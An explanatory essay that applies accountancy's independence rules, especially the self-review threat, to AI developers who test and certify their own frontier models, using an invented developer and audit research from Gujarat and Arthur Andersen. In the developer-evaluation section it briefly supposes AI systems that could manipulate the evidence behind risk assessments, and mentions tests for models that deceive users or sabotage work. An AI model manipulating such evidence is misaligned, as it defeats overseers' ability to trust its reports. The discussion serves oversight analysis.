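# Self-review threats when AI developers evaluate or certify their own systems

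## What independence means in assurance, and how AI developers test their own systems

A self-review threat is the risk that a reviewer will fail to judge earlier work properly because they or a colleague did it and their current judgement relies on it. The term comes from accountancy's ethics rules. In a typical case, an audit firm helps a company value its assets and must later decide whether the value in the accounts is right.

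Companies that build the most capable ("frontier") AI models also test them for dangerous abilities, design the protections against misuse, judge whether those protections are good enough and publish the conclusion. They use their own models for parts of this work, such as scoring test answers. Regulators, customers, investors and the public then have to decide how far to trust the conclusion. Accountants have long faced a comparable problem and have developed a vocabulary and a procedure for dealing with it.

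### Assurance and its three parties

Assurance is an independent party's conclusion, based on evidence, that raises users' confidence in someone else's statement. Suppose a brewery publishes its plants' greenhouse gas emissions for last year, and a supermarket chain wants to use the figure to choose suppliers. The brewery would like the figure to be low, and the supermarket can't inspect the boilers, so an outside firm examines the meters, fuel records and arithmetic and writes a report. The brewery is the responsible party because it answers for the emissions, the outside firm is the assurer ("practitioner" in the standards), and the supermarket is an intended user.

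The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the international standards for assurance. Its *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) is the general standard for assurance on anything other than historical financial information, and the accompanying framework makes the three roles part of the definition of an assurance engagement. Every engagement has at least three separate parties, and the assurer can be neither the responsible party nor an intended user. The responsible party may hire the assurer, and often does. Users can too, as ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales, points out, and the assurer has to demonstrate independence either way.

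Two of the parties may belong to the same organisation. The IAASB gives the example of a supervisory board that wants assurance about information from the executive board below it. The directors of an AI company could similarly be the intended users of an assurance report on its research division, if an independent practitioner reached the conclusion.

IAASB also distinguishes two kinds of engagement. In an attestation engagement, the brewery, or someone working for it, measures the emissions and the assurer checks the result. In a direct engagement, the assurer measures the emissions. IAASB concedes that the assurer is then no longer independent of the figures. A direct engagement is valuable because the assurer is independent of the brewery and its emissions, and because of the quality of the evidence. The assurer calibrates the monitoring devices or tests someone else's calibration, which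 a firm that only compiled the statement would not do. Outside assessments of AI models divide in roughly the same way. Some organisations judge whether a developer's evidence supports its claims, while others run their own tests.

Assurance conclusions also vary in strength. In "reasonable assurance", the assurer reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and gives a positive opinion. "Limited assurance" involves less work, and the assurer concludes only that nothing has come to their attention to suggest a material misstatement. A statement that testers "found no evidence" of a dangerous ability has, at best, the form of a limited-assurance conclusion.

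By these definitions, a developer's own safety evaluation is not assurance, however carefully it is done. Like the brewery's emissions figure, it is information that the responsible party has produced about something it answers for, and that an assurer could then examine. To avoid confusing users, IAASB tells practitioners whose work falls outside the definition not to use the words "assurance", "audit" and "review" inappropriately in their reports. AI companies are under no such rule, so readers have to make the distinction themselves.

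### The accountants' code and its five threats

A sister body, the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA), sets the rules on independence in its *International Code of Ethics for Professional Accountants* (IESBA Code). Professional bodies apply the Code to their members. For example, ACCA's *The Chartered Certified Accountants’ Code of Ethics and Conduct* (2026) incorporates the 2025 edition.

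Part 4A of the Code governs independence in audits and reviews of financial statements. Part 4B governs other assurance work, such as assurance on internal controls, legal compliance and non-financial information like greenhouse gas statements. A newer Part 5 covers certain sustainability engagements, according to a staff guide (IESBA, 2026). The examples in Part 4B are not exhaustive, so an accountancy firm that gave assurance on an AI developer's safety claims would presumably come under it. The developer's engineers would not, so for them the Code is only an analogy. The analogy is closer than it may seem, because the Code's basic provisions apply to accountants on a company's payroll as well as to outside auditors, and its definition of self-review expressly extends to colleagues in the same "employing organization".

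Paragraph 120.6 A3 of the Code sorts threats to professional judgement into five categories. The AI examples below are invented.

| Threat | What can go wrong | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | A financial or other interest sways the reviewer. | An employee who holds company shares decides whether a borderline test result should delay a launch. |
| Self-review | The reviewer does not properly judge earlier work, by the reviewer or a colleague, on which the present judgement relies. | The team that wrote a biology test decides whether the test is good enough to support a safety conclusion. |
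| Advocacy | The reviewer promotes a client's or employer's position until objectivity suffers. | A researcher who has told legislators that a model is safe then weighs the evidence on its safety. |
| Familiarity | A long or close relationship makes the reviewer too sympathetic or too accepting. | An outside tester who has worked with the same staff for years takes their explanation of a failed test on trust. |
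| Intimidation | Real or perceived pressure deters the reviewer from acting objectively. | A contractor softens a finding for fear of losing access to the next model. |

A self-review threat arises whenever reviewers rely on an earlier judgement or piece of work that they or their organisation produced. It can arise even when the reviewers are honest and have no financial stake in the result. Giving the review to a colleague may reduce the threat but does not remove it, because the colleague is still relying on the organisation's own work. If the earlier work plays no part in the present judgement, there is no self-review threat, though there may be other problems.

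External assurers can also face a self-review threat. An assurer sometimes begins with a "readiness review", a trial examination in which it also gives the client advice. ICAEW warns that this can compromise the later engagement, and recommends that the assurer not design or implement the client's controls. The assurer may criticise a draft, but should take care not to start writing it.

One arrangement can also create several threats. Under Part 4B, a firm that takes on management responsibility for what it is examining creates self-review, self-interest and familiarity threats, and possibly an advocacy threat. The Code prohibits this. More commonly, the client negotiates and pays the fee, which by definition creates a self-interest threat, but the firm may go ahead if it can show that the threat is small enough.

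### Identifying, evaluating and addressing a threat

Under the Code's three steps, the accountant identifies the threats, evaluates whether each is "small enough", meaning at an acceptable level, and addresses those that are not.

How serious a threat is depends on the facts of the case. In an example from IESBA's staff guide, an audit firm has given its client tax advice. The simpler the advice and the less judgement it involved, the lower the self-review threat is likely to be. By the same reasoning, an AI developer has little room to favour its own earlier work when it marks a multiple-choice test against a fixed answer key, but a great deal when it must decide whether a model's odd behaviour amounted to deception. The accountant must also consider threats in combination, since two that look minor separately may not be minor together.

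An accountant can address a threat that is too high by removing the circumstance that causes it, applying safeguards, or declining or ending the work. Under the Code, a safeguard must "effectively" reduce the threat to an acceptable level, so a procedure that only looks reassuring does not qualify. Common safeguards are having separate staff perform a conflicting service and having someone who took no part in the work review it. For audits of public interest entities, such as listed companies, the Code does not let firms use safeguards to address self-review threats from non-audit services. If the facts change, the accountant must evaluate the threat again. Under Part 4B, the firm must also document the threat and either the safeguards it applied or, if it accepted the threat without safeguards after significant analysis, its reasons.

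Accountants judge what is acceptable using the "reasonable and informed third party" test. The accountant considers whether an impartial person, weighing all the relevant facts that the accountant knows or could reasonably be expected to know, would probably reach the same conclusion. That person need not be an accountant but must have enough knowledge and experience to understand the matter.

*Exploring the IESBA Code*, a series of teaching notes from the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), illustrates the procedure with a company's director of accounting policy. The chief executive wants to enter a new market and has promised the team large bonuses if it can get the job done, "whatever it takes". The director finds emails that suggest money has gone to external bank accounts in the target country. In a later instalment, IFAC applies the third-party test and concludes that the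 self-interest, familiarity and intimidation threats exceed an acceptable level. The self-review threat does not, but only because the director had no part in drawing up the plan. Similarly, an AI developer that assigns evaluation to staff who did not build the model has dealt with the self-review threat, but those staff may still hold shares in the company and report to an executive who wants a launch.

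The test is limited because it is a thought experiment conducted by the person whose judgement is in doubt, and no actual outsider takes part. It also assumes a third party who knows everything relevant that the evaluator knows, whereas a real reader of a developer's safety document has only what the developer chose to publish.

Accountants divide independence into two parts and require both. Independence of mind means being able to reach a conclusion unaffected by influences that compromise professional judgement. Independence in appearance means there are no facts so significant that a reasonable and informed third party would probably conclude that someone's integrity, objectivity or scepticism had suffered. A scrupulous evaluator on a developer's payroll may well have independence of mind, but nobody outside can verify it, and being on the payroll is enough to put independence in appearance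 in question.

### How a developer evaluates a frontier model

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says its members' safety frameworks typically follow a two-stage process. Internal teams carry out both stages. They first assess whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it could contribute to severe harm, for instance by substantially helping someone develop a biological weapon. If it has, the developer applies protections, tests how well they work, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable for further training or release.

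The thresholds come from a safety framework that the developer writes for itself. One example is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which the company calls voluntary. One of its thresholds is a model's ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain and then deploy chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic will treat another threshold, on automating AI research, as crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is a plausible cause of much of the increase. Anthropic itself decides whether either condition has been met, which takes considerable judgement. The company also states that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations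 will settle whether a model has passed a threshold.

Capability tests measure what a model can do when someone tries to get the most out of it. Alignment tests measure what it tends to do, such as whether it deceives users or sabotages work. Anthropic plans to combine observing its models' behaviour with studying their internal workings (interpretability) and trying to defeat its own auditing methods.

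The developer then turns to protections. Anthropic's protections for the lower of its two weapons thresholds include automated classifiers that guard against dangerous use, access controls for trusted users it exempts from those classifiers, payments to outsiders who find ways around the protections ("bug bounties"), and security against theft of the model. Staff and outside specialists also "red-team" the protections, attacking them to find weaknesses.

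Developers publish the results in two main kinds of document. A system card accompanies a particular model and describes the tests and their outcomes. A risk report also argues for a conclusion. Under Anthropic's policy, its risk reports should combine capabilities, the specific ways a model might cause harm and the protections in place to reach an overall level of risk, and explain whether the company believes the benefits justify it. Anthropic publishes the reports with redactions. The developer's management decides whether to release a model.

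In the three-party relationship, the developer is always the responsible party. It also sets the criteria, takes the measurements and draws the conclusion. Only the assurer's role is open to someone else, and the developer largely decides whether anyone fills it. Anthropic aims to submit its risk reports to independent external parties. Its plans for the automated-research threshold include review by at least one external party that is, among other things, expert, candid and "disinterested". Since April 2026, Anthropic has also allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in the company's governance, to request such reviews and approve the choice of reviewers. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI welcomed the risk reports for improving transparency but observed that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Anthropic says it would probably be best for third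 parties to decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate.

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three roles for outside evaluators. In confirmation, they re-run the developer's tests or check its methods and reasoning. In robustness, they apply methods of their own choosing. In supplementation, they provide the developer with expertise or extra help. Confirmation resembles an attestation engagement, and robustness resembles a direct engagement. Supplementation is closer to staffing, and the Forum describes it as less about evaluating safety claims. A developer that says "external experts took part in our testing" could mean any of the three.

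Anthropic expects that AI systems may themselves come to do much of the research and analysis behind risk assessment, and that by then they might be able to manipulate the evidence. The accountants' Code lists a milder version of this danger among its biases: automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated system's output even when human reasoning or contrary information casts doubt on it.

### What "certify" can mean

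A company that "certifies" its model as safe may be doing one of several things, and the international vocabulary for testing and inspection helps to tell them apart. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), from the two main international standards organisations, classifies assessments by who performs them:

- **First-party:** the organisation that provides the product, or that is itself under assessment, does the work.
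- **Second-party:** someone with a user's interest in the product does it. Purchasers are the obvious case, but ISO/IEC also puts here the regulators who enforce product laws to protect the public.
- **Third-party:** the assessor is independent of the provider and has no user's interest either.

Who controls an assessment matters more than who carries it out. ISO/IEC classes a company's internal audit as first-party even when an outside consultant performs it, provided the consultant acts on the company's behalf and under its control. People in AI use "third-party evaluator" more loosely, for any organisation outside the developer that tests its models or reviews its claims. Some of that work would be first-party assessment in ISO/IEC's terms, especially work that supplements the developer's own and is done under its direction.

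A first-party statement that a product meets specified requirements is called a declaration. Certification is the third-party equivalent, which ISO describes as written assurance from an independent body. "Self-certification" is therefore a declaration. In accreditation, an authoritative body attests that a testing or certification organisation is competent and impartial. A certificate covers only the requirements that someone has specified, and ISO/IEC adds that it provides no legal guarantee of its own. At present, the obvious requirements for certifying a frontier model would be thresholds that its developer wrote.

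A licence is permission from a public authority to do something that would otherwise be unlawful. Depending on the law, the authority may base the licence on its own tests, a certificate or the applicant's declaration. If it relies on the declaration alone, the licence still rests on the developer's own evaluation.

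## Finding the self-review in a developer's evaluation

### Assertion or verdict

One can argue that the self-review category doesn't apply to a developer's report on its own model, because the report is only the responsible party's assertion.

The argument starts from the fact that independence is the assurer's duty. Under Part 4B of the accountants' Code, in ACCA's edition, a firm must be independent of its "assurance client", which means the responsible party and anyone else who takes responsibility for the information. The client has no duty to be independent of itself. A company that prepares information constantly relies on its own earlier work. For example, this year's emissions total depends on readings its staff took and a method its staff chose. If that is a self-review threat, every set of accounts contains thousands of them, and the label no longer distinguishes one case from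 another. On this argument, a reader who distrusts an assertion should look for an assurer rather than object that the author lacks independence.

Hiring outsiders to help doesn't stop an evaluation from being the developer's own. If a client has someone else do the measuring but takes responsibility for the result, the result is still the client's. A new section of the Code, in force from 15 December 2026, likewise treats the work of experts whom a client engages to help prepare information as management's work. A developer's risk report is therefore not assurance just because university biologists worked on it.

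This is all correct, but there are two replies. The first is that readers treat the report as a verdict. A regulator with no other evidence will read "the risk is low" as a finding. The IAASB anticipates a similar problem with accountants' reports, and exempts some engagements from its assurance standards even though they contain opinions "from which a user may derive some assurance". The exemption applies only if the opinions are incidental, the report is for named users only, those users have a written understanding that the engagement is not meant as assurance, and the report does not present it as assurance. A developer that posts a risk report on its website has no such understanding with its readers. Still, readers' mistakes don't change what kind of document the report is, and a clear label on the front page would meet much of this complaint.

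A self-review threat can arise within a developer without any outside auditor, because developers employ people to check their colleagues' work. For example, a safety team reviews test results, and a committee reviews the safety team's argument. The Code's examples of self-review threats for accountants in business include an accountant who carries out the feasibility study for buying another company and then decides how to account for the purchase, even though no assurer is involved. The IAASB also defines an internal audit function as one that performs "assurance and consulting activities" within an entity, so it recognises that one part of an organisation can check another.

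The self-review category applies to individual judgements inside a developer's report, while assurance concerns the report as a whole. A reader who has only the report needs to know whether its internal checking is good. The objection that the self-review label would apply everywhere is partly right, because a long evaluation will contain many self-review threats. Pointing one out is therefore useful only if one can also say what depends on it.

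### Three tests for a self-review threat

The Code's definition breaks down into three questions that a reader can ask about any judgement in an evaluation:

1. Was there an earlier judgement or activity?
2. Did the same person or organisation do it?
3. Does the present judgement rely on it?

If the answer to all three questions is yes, there is a self-review threat, though the reviewer may still judge the earlier work well.

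Routine work can count as an earlier activity. Under *Government Auditing Standards*, the US Government Accountability Office's rules for audits of government bodies and programmes, an audit organisation faces a self-review threat if it prepared the original data behind the records it is examining. By analogy, running a model through a test counts even if the staff who ran it had no decisions to make. Tools count as well, since under the Code, technology that accountants in business or their employer helped to design may create a self-review threat. A developer's in-house testing software would qualify, and so would a grader model it had built.

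It is easy to misjudge whether the evaluators and the team that built the system belong to the same organisation, because a developer can point to separate teams. The Code counts a colleague's work along with one's own. GAO treats all the offices and units of an audit organisation, and any affiliates under common control, as a single organisation. GAO wrote that rule for auditors, but the reason for it also applies to developers. Moving the evaluators into a separately named subsidiary changes little if the same parent company controls both teams.

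A contractor who writes test questions to a developer's specification is helping the developer prepare its information, so the questions count as the developer's work. If the developer later asks the same contractor whether the results are convincing, the contractor has a self-review threat too. The Code's new rules on external experts cover this situation by requiring an accountant who wants to use an expert's work to consider whether the expert will be relying on their own earlier judgements, or on data they produced for the same company.

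Before an audit firm sells a client another service, it has to ask whether the results could affect the accounts or the controls behind them, and whether its audit team will then evaluate or rely on the firm's own work. A developer can use a simpler check and ask whether its present conclusion could still hold if the earlier work were badly wrong. For example, if a team tested a model on both hacking and French literature, the literature test creates no self-review threat when the team writes about hacking, because its conclusions about hacking don't depend on that test.

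### An invented evaluation in eight steps

Suppose a developer called Tarn has trained a new model and wants to know whether it could help people break into water companies' computer networks. Its threat team starts from a national cybersecurity agency's public report on such attacks. The team bases its scenario on a lone amateur and sets aside the possibility that a skilled gang uses the model to attack hundreds of companies at once. The policy team then sets the threshold: Tarn will treat the model as dangerous if it can carry out most of an intrusion that would otherwise need a professional.

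To measure this, the evaluation team prepares 40 "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must find a hidden piece of text on a deliberately insecure computer. A contractor writes 15 of them to the team's specification. The team decides that solving 20 would put the model over the threshold. The engineers who trained the model then try to draw out its abilities, a process known as elicitation. They give it hacking tools, adjust its instructions and let it retry, and they stop after a week because the scores have levelled off.

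A university laboratory that has no other part in the project marks the transcripts with the evaluation team's marking guide. The model has solved 17 exercises and come close on six more. The evaluation team attributes the near misses to poor long-range planning and concludes that the model is below the threshold. The safeguards team therefore builds the lighter of two possible sets of protections and tests them with attacks an amateur might try. The chief executive and a safety committee read a four-page summary and approve the release.

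| Step | Who did it | Later step that relies on it | Is the link self-review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat scenario | Threat team, using an agency's report | Threshold, test design and everything after | Yes for the choice of scenario, no for the agency's facts |
| 2. Threshold | Policy team | Test design, interpretation | Yes |
| 3. Test design | Evaluation team, with a contractor | Elicitation, grading, interpretation | Yes, except for grading, which the laboratory does |
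| 4. Elicitation | Engineers who trained the model | Interpretation | Yes |
| 5. Grading | University laboratory | Interpretation | No |
| 6. Interpretation | Evaluation team | Protections, release decision | Yes |
| 7. Protections | Safeguards team | Release decision | Yes |
| 8. Release decision | Chief executive and safety committee | Evaluation of Tarn's next model | Yes, when that evaluation comes |

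The laboratory's marking is the only step Tarn can rely on without reviewing its own work. The laboratory will avoid the generous marking that Tarn's own staff might have been tempted into, but its marks help less than one might expect because nobody has asked it whether the exercises or the marking guide are any good. If Tarn had used one of its own models as the grader, this step would have been self-review too.

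Self-review is easiest to see between test design and interpretation, because the same team does both. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) suggests that someone reviewing the method should ask whether capture-the-flag exercises test real offensive ability or only puzzle-solving, and whether they are too easy to give any warning or too hard to reveal risks that are already within reach. Tarn's evaluation team presumably asked such questions when it designed the exercises, and was satisfied with the answers. When the model scores 17, the team is likely to favour explanations that don't fault the exercises, such as poor planning by the model. An outsider might instead suspect a quirk in the exercises. If such a quirk caused all six near misses, the true score would be 23, which is over the threshold.

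The crucial judgement in elicitation is when to stop. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that testers have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out everything a model can do. In their example, GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflow vulnerabilities (a common kind of programming flaw) in the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark. When another project gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when allowed several. Tarn's model is only three exercises short of the threshold, so the conclusion depends heavily on the engineers' judgement that the scores had levelled off, which the evaluation team took from its colleagues.

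A mistake in the threat scenario would be the hardest to notice later. Every later team works from the threat team's scenario of a lone amateur, so even flawless exercises, elicitation and marking would reveal little about the gang. Barnett and Thiergart make the general point that evaluators are limited by how well they can identify which capabilities to investigate. The safety committee could reopen the question, but it has little reason to if the summary was written on the assumption that the threat is a lone amateur.

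The protections step also contains a self-review threat, because the safeguards team tests what it has built. GAO gives a close parallel in which an audit organisation reports on how well a system works after designing or implementing it. The eight steps are only a convenient division, and a finer one would reveal more cases like this.

The release decision itself becomes earlier work that later evaluations can rely on. When Tarn evaluates its next model, someone will probably argue that it is only slightly more capable than the last one, which the company judged safe enough to release. The committee would then be relying on its own decision and all the judgements behind it. After several models, Tarn could have released something far more capable than the model it first examined, without anyone having assessed the whole change.

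### Telling self-review from self-interest

Self-review and self-interest often occur together, but they need different remedies. A reviewer can tell them apart by asking whether the problem would remain if nobody gained from the result. If Tarn's staff owned no shares, earned fixed salaries and had no launch date to meet, the evaluation team would still be interpreting the score using the assumptions it had built into the exercises, so that problem is self-review. If Tarn instead gave the interpretation to a newcomer who took no part in the earlier steps but would receive a bonus if the model were released, removing the bonus would remove the problem, so that threat is self-interest.

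Self-interest and self-review also tend to produce different errors. People who profit from a release will lean towards finding the model safe, while people who review their own work will tend to leave its mistakes in place. Those mistakes can make the model look either safer or more dangerous than it is. For example, a set of exercises that is too easy exaggerates the danger, and its designers may defend it as stubbornly as one that is too hard. A developer's record of sometimes publishing alarming results is therefore some evidence against self-interest but very little against self-review.

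GAO counts it as a self-interest threat when an audit organisation discovers a significant error while evaluating the results of its own previous service. Before the discovery, the auditors face a self-review threat because they might overlook the error. Once they know about it, they have something to gain by keeping quiet. If Tarn's evaluation team found that a faulty setting had cut short half of the model's attempts, it would likewise move from a self-review threat to a self-interest threat.

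Even a team that felt no embarrassment could fail to see what was wrong with its own exercises, and a developer can't fix that by changing how it pays people. Counting the avoidance of embarrassment as a gain in every case would therefore turn a good deal of self-review into self-interest, but not all of it.

### How US government auditors divide the threats

The Code has five categories of threat, while GAO has seven: self-interest, self-review, bias, familiarity, undue influence, management participation and structural threats. The edition in force is GAO's *Government Auditing Standards 2024 Revision* (2024), which applies to performance audits that begin, and financial audits of periods that begin, on or after 15 December 2025. GAO's *PSU No. 101*, a bulletin covering standards issued from April to June 2026, still cites this revision. Its main changes concern how audit organisations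 manage quality. The seven threats have the same wording in the superseded 2018 edition, which GAO's *Independence* reproduces.

GAO's self-review category is narrower than the Code's. It covers only earlier judgements and services that the auditor made or provided as part of "nonaudit services", such as designing a system for the body under audit. Read literally, it would exclude most of the links at Tarn, where no auditor has sold a client anything, so the Code's wording suits a developer's internal reviewers better.

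GAO's undue influence category largely overlaps with the Code's intimidation category. GAO's examples include unreasonable time limits on the work and someone else's authority to overrule the report's content. GAO has no advocacy category but has three categories that the Code lacks.

GAO lists bias as a threat that arises from political, ideological, social or other convictions. Its examples include strong preconceptions about a programme's objectives and loyalty to a particular group or entity. This category suits beliefs that a developer's staff share, such as the belief that the world will be safer if their company stays ahead of its rivals, which is neither a financial interest nor a piece of earlier work. It would also cover an outside evaluator who was convinced that nobody should build the kind of model being evaluated. The nearest threat in the Code is familiarity. The Code also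 warns of groupthink and confirmation bias, but as influences on how accountants assess threats rather than as a separate category of threat.

An auditor participates in management when it takes on a manager's role, for example by voting on a management committee, approving policy or drawing up management's plan to correct the faults the audit found. Under the Code, this creates several threats. At a developer, the obvious case is a head of evaluations who also votes on whether to release the model.

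Structural threats come from the auditors' place in the organisation, such as when an audit function is within the reporting line of the area it audits. An evaluation team at Tarn would face this threat if it reported to the head of research. Under the Code, one would have to show that the arrangement led to intimidation or some other threat, whereas under GAO's standards the organisation chart is enough to identify the problem. That makes the category useful to outsiders, who can't know what pressure anyone felt.

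GAO does allow that internal auditors in government can be structurally independent, but only for reports to people inside the organisation. The head of audit must meet five conditions:

- be accountable to the head or deputy head of the organisation, or to its governing body;
- report results both to the head or deputy head and to the governing body;
- sit outside the management of the unit under audit;
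- have access to the governing body;
- be far enough removed from pressure to report objectively without fear of reprisal.

If Tarn's evaluators met similar conditions, their report might give its board a reasonably independent view of the research division's work. If Tarn published the report, it would still be the company's own assertion.

The table below sorts some typical situations at a developer under both schemes. Several could reasonably go in more than one category.

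| Situation | Under the Code | Under GAO's standards |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who judge test results hold shares in the company | Self-interest | Self-interest |
| The team that wrote a test decides whether it was adequate | Self-review | Closest to self-review, though outside the literal definition |
| The company's public spokesperson on safety later weighs the evidence | Advocacy | Bias, if the views are firmly held |
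| Evaluators have worked with the same engineers for years | Familiarity | Familiarity |
| An evaluator fears dismissal over an unwelcome finding | Intimidation | Undue influence |
| A launch date leaves two days for the final review | Intimidation, or self-interest if pay depends on the date | Undue influence |
| Staff all believe that the company's success makes the world safer | No clear place; familiarity is nearest | Bias |
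| The head of evaluations votes on release | Self-review, along with others | Management participation |
| The evaluation team reports to the head of research | Intimidation, if it leads to pressure | Structural |

Under the Code, accountants in business may promote their employer's legitimate aims as long as they say nothing false or misleading, and this usually creates no advocacy threat. Speaking up for the company is therefore unlikely to be a problem in itself, but it becomes one when the spokesperson also has to judge the evidence impartially.

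Launch dates are harder to classify, because a date creates a threat only if someone has a reason to care about it. A bonus for meeting the date creates a self-interest threat, and fear of the consequences of missing it creates an intimidation threat. A tight date can also make an existing self-review threat worse. With two days for the final review, Tarn's safety committee could re-examine perhaps one or two of the seven earlier steps, and would have to rely on its colleagues' conclusions for the rest.

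## How much dependence distorts judgement: evidence from auditing

Finding several self-review threats in an evaluation like Tarn's doesn't show how much they distorted its conclusion. Outside reviews of AI developers' risk reports give a little direct evidence. Auditing offers much more, because researchers have studied it for decades and errors are sometimes discovered later, when someone repeats a measurement or a company admits that its accounts were wrong. The results are fairly clear for self-interest and much less so for self-review.

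### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happens when auditors no longer depend on the companies they audit. In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants that could pollute heavily had to send the state regulator an audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and sample the plant's air and water emissions.

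The system already had safeguards on paper. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running. But plant operators said they paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while sampling and analysis at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the samples.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For 2009 and 2010 the researchers put 233 of them, chosen at random, under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

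- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, and nothing from the plant.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

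Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants audited under the old rules. Auditors there had reported 93% of plants as within the limit for particulates, a harmful component of boiler smoke, but the colleges found that 59% were over it. The auditors' figures clustered just under the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention.

| | Old rules | New rules |
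|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' particulate readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

The new rules therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once also reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement can't have come only from honest firms replacing dishonest ones.

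Plants under the new rules also polluted less than the others. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, accounted for almost all of the reduction, so the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group also enlarged the average effect, which fell to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings.

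The experiment doesn't show which of the four changes produced the effect. Every plant under the new rules got the first three together, and the sample was too small to test each one separately. The changes also depend on each other. A central pool would achieve little if plants could still shop for a lenient auditor, as would random assignment if the fee didn't cover the cost of sampling.

Two comparisons by Duflo and colleagues hint at which parts of the Gujarat reforms mattered, though neither was randomised. When accuracy pay began, reported pollution at plants under the new rules rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the others. Audit firms that had recently had a reading repeated also became more accurate, even at plants under the old rules. Anyone who wants to change who pays AI evaluators can therefore cite Gujarat in support of a whole package of reforms, but not in support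 of changing the payer alone.

Gujarat was also an extreme case, in which many auditors were apparently inventing numbers. Credit ratings are a milder case. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between the ratings was wider where the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

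### Auditors who also sold other services

The Gujarat auditors had little earlier work of their own to defend, so we can learn almost nothing about self-review from the experiment. Researchers have mostly studied self-review by looking at accounting firms that sold other services to the companies they audited. A firm that designs a client's financial systems and then audits the figures they produce is relying on its own work. Non-audit services brought in 66% of the major US firms' revenue by 1999, according to *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006). After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which banned firms from selling many of these services to their audit clients.

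Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004), in *Auditor Independence, Non‐Audit Services, and Restatements*, asked whether the ban was justified. They took companies that had restated their accounts (corrected figures already published) and compared the fees they paid their auditors between 1995 and 2000 with those paid by similar companies. If self-review did serious damage, one would expect the restating companies to have bought more systems design or internal audit work from their auditors. The researchers found no statistically significant sign of this for either service. Companies that bought tax services from their auditors restated less often.

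This is evidence against a large self-review effect, but it is weaker than it might seem. A restatement requires both an error and someone who finds it, and self-review mainly makes errors less likely to be found. An auditor who overlooked faults in a system that its own firm had designed would cause fewer restatements, at least until somebody else noticed, so a low count could reflect either good auditing or missed errors. Fees are also an awkward measure because a firm with a large consulting contract has both earlier work to defend and money to lose. Even a strong association wouldn't have shown which of the two mattered.

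Researchers also disagree about how to read the study. Moore and colleagues list it among those suggesting that consulting fees bias auditors, while others count it among those that found no harm. Palmrose, who co-wrote the study, held a professorship named after PricewaterhouseCoopers when she co-wrote an article calling the US securities regulator's earlier rule on auditor independence a failure of the regulatory process. That doesn't make the study's numbers wrong, but it shows that researchers who study auditors' conflicts of interest can have conflicts too.

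### What a new reviewer finds

A more direct test of self-review is to replace the reviewer and see whether old errors come to light. The results are hard to interpret, since companies with bad accounts change auditors more often, sometimes because the old auditor objected to something.

Singer and Zhang (2018), in *Auditor Tenure and the Timeliness of Misstatement Discovery*, avoided this problem by using the 2002 collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. All of Andersen's clients had to find a new auditor, whatever state their accounts were in. The researchers identified 87 former clients whose accounts had contained errors since 2000 or 2001 that were still there when the new auditor arrived. They matched these with 868 companies of similar size that had errors beginning in the same quarter but kept the same auditor, another large firm, throughout.

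Errors at the former Andersen clients lasted for an average of 2.98 annual reports, about 13% less than the 3.43 at companies that kept their auditor. Andersen would normally have signed the first one or two of those reports, so the reduction is larger as a share of the time the new auditor had. Even so, the new auditors didn't find most of these errors straight away.

Some Andersen clients followed their old audit team to its new employer. Singer and Zhang couldn't observe directly which clients did, so they estimated the likelihood for each company. The benefit was smaller where that likelihood was higher, as one would expect if the new people made the difference. Singer and Zhang also considered whether the new auditors had simply worked harder because Andersen's clients looked risky. If so, the effect should have been larger for clients of the Andersen offices involved in the best-known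 scandals, but it wasn't significantly larger.

Singer and Zhang's study is probably the closest thing to a measurement of self-review in the field, but it doesn't separate self-review from familiarity and self-interest. The new auditors had no earlier opinion to defend, but they also had no friendships with the client's managers and no blame to fear for the original mistake. Singer and Zhang also had no data on whether the auditor, the company or a regulator started each correction.

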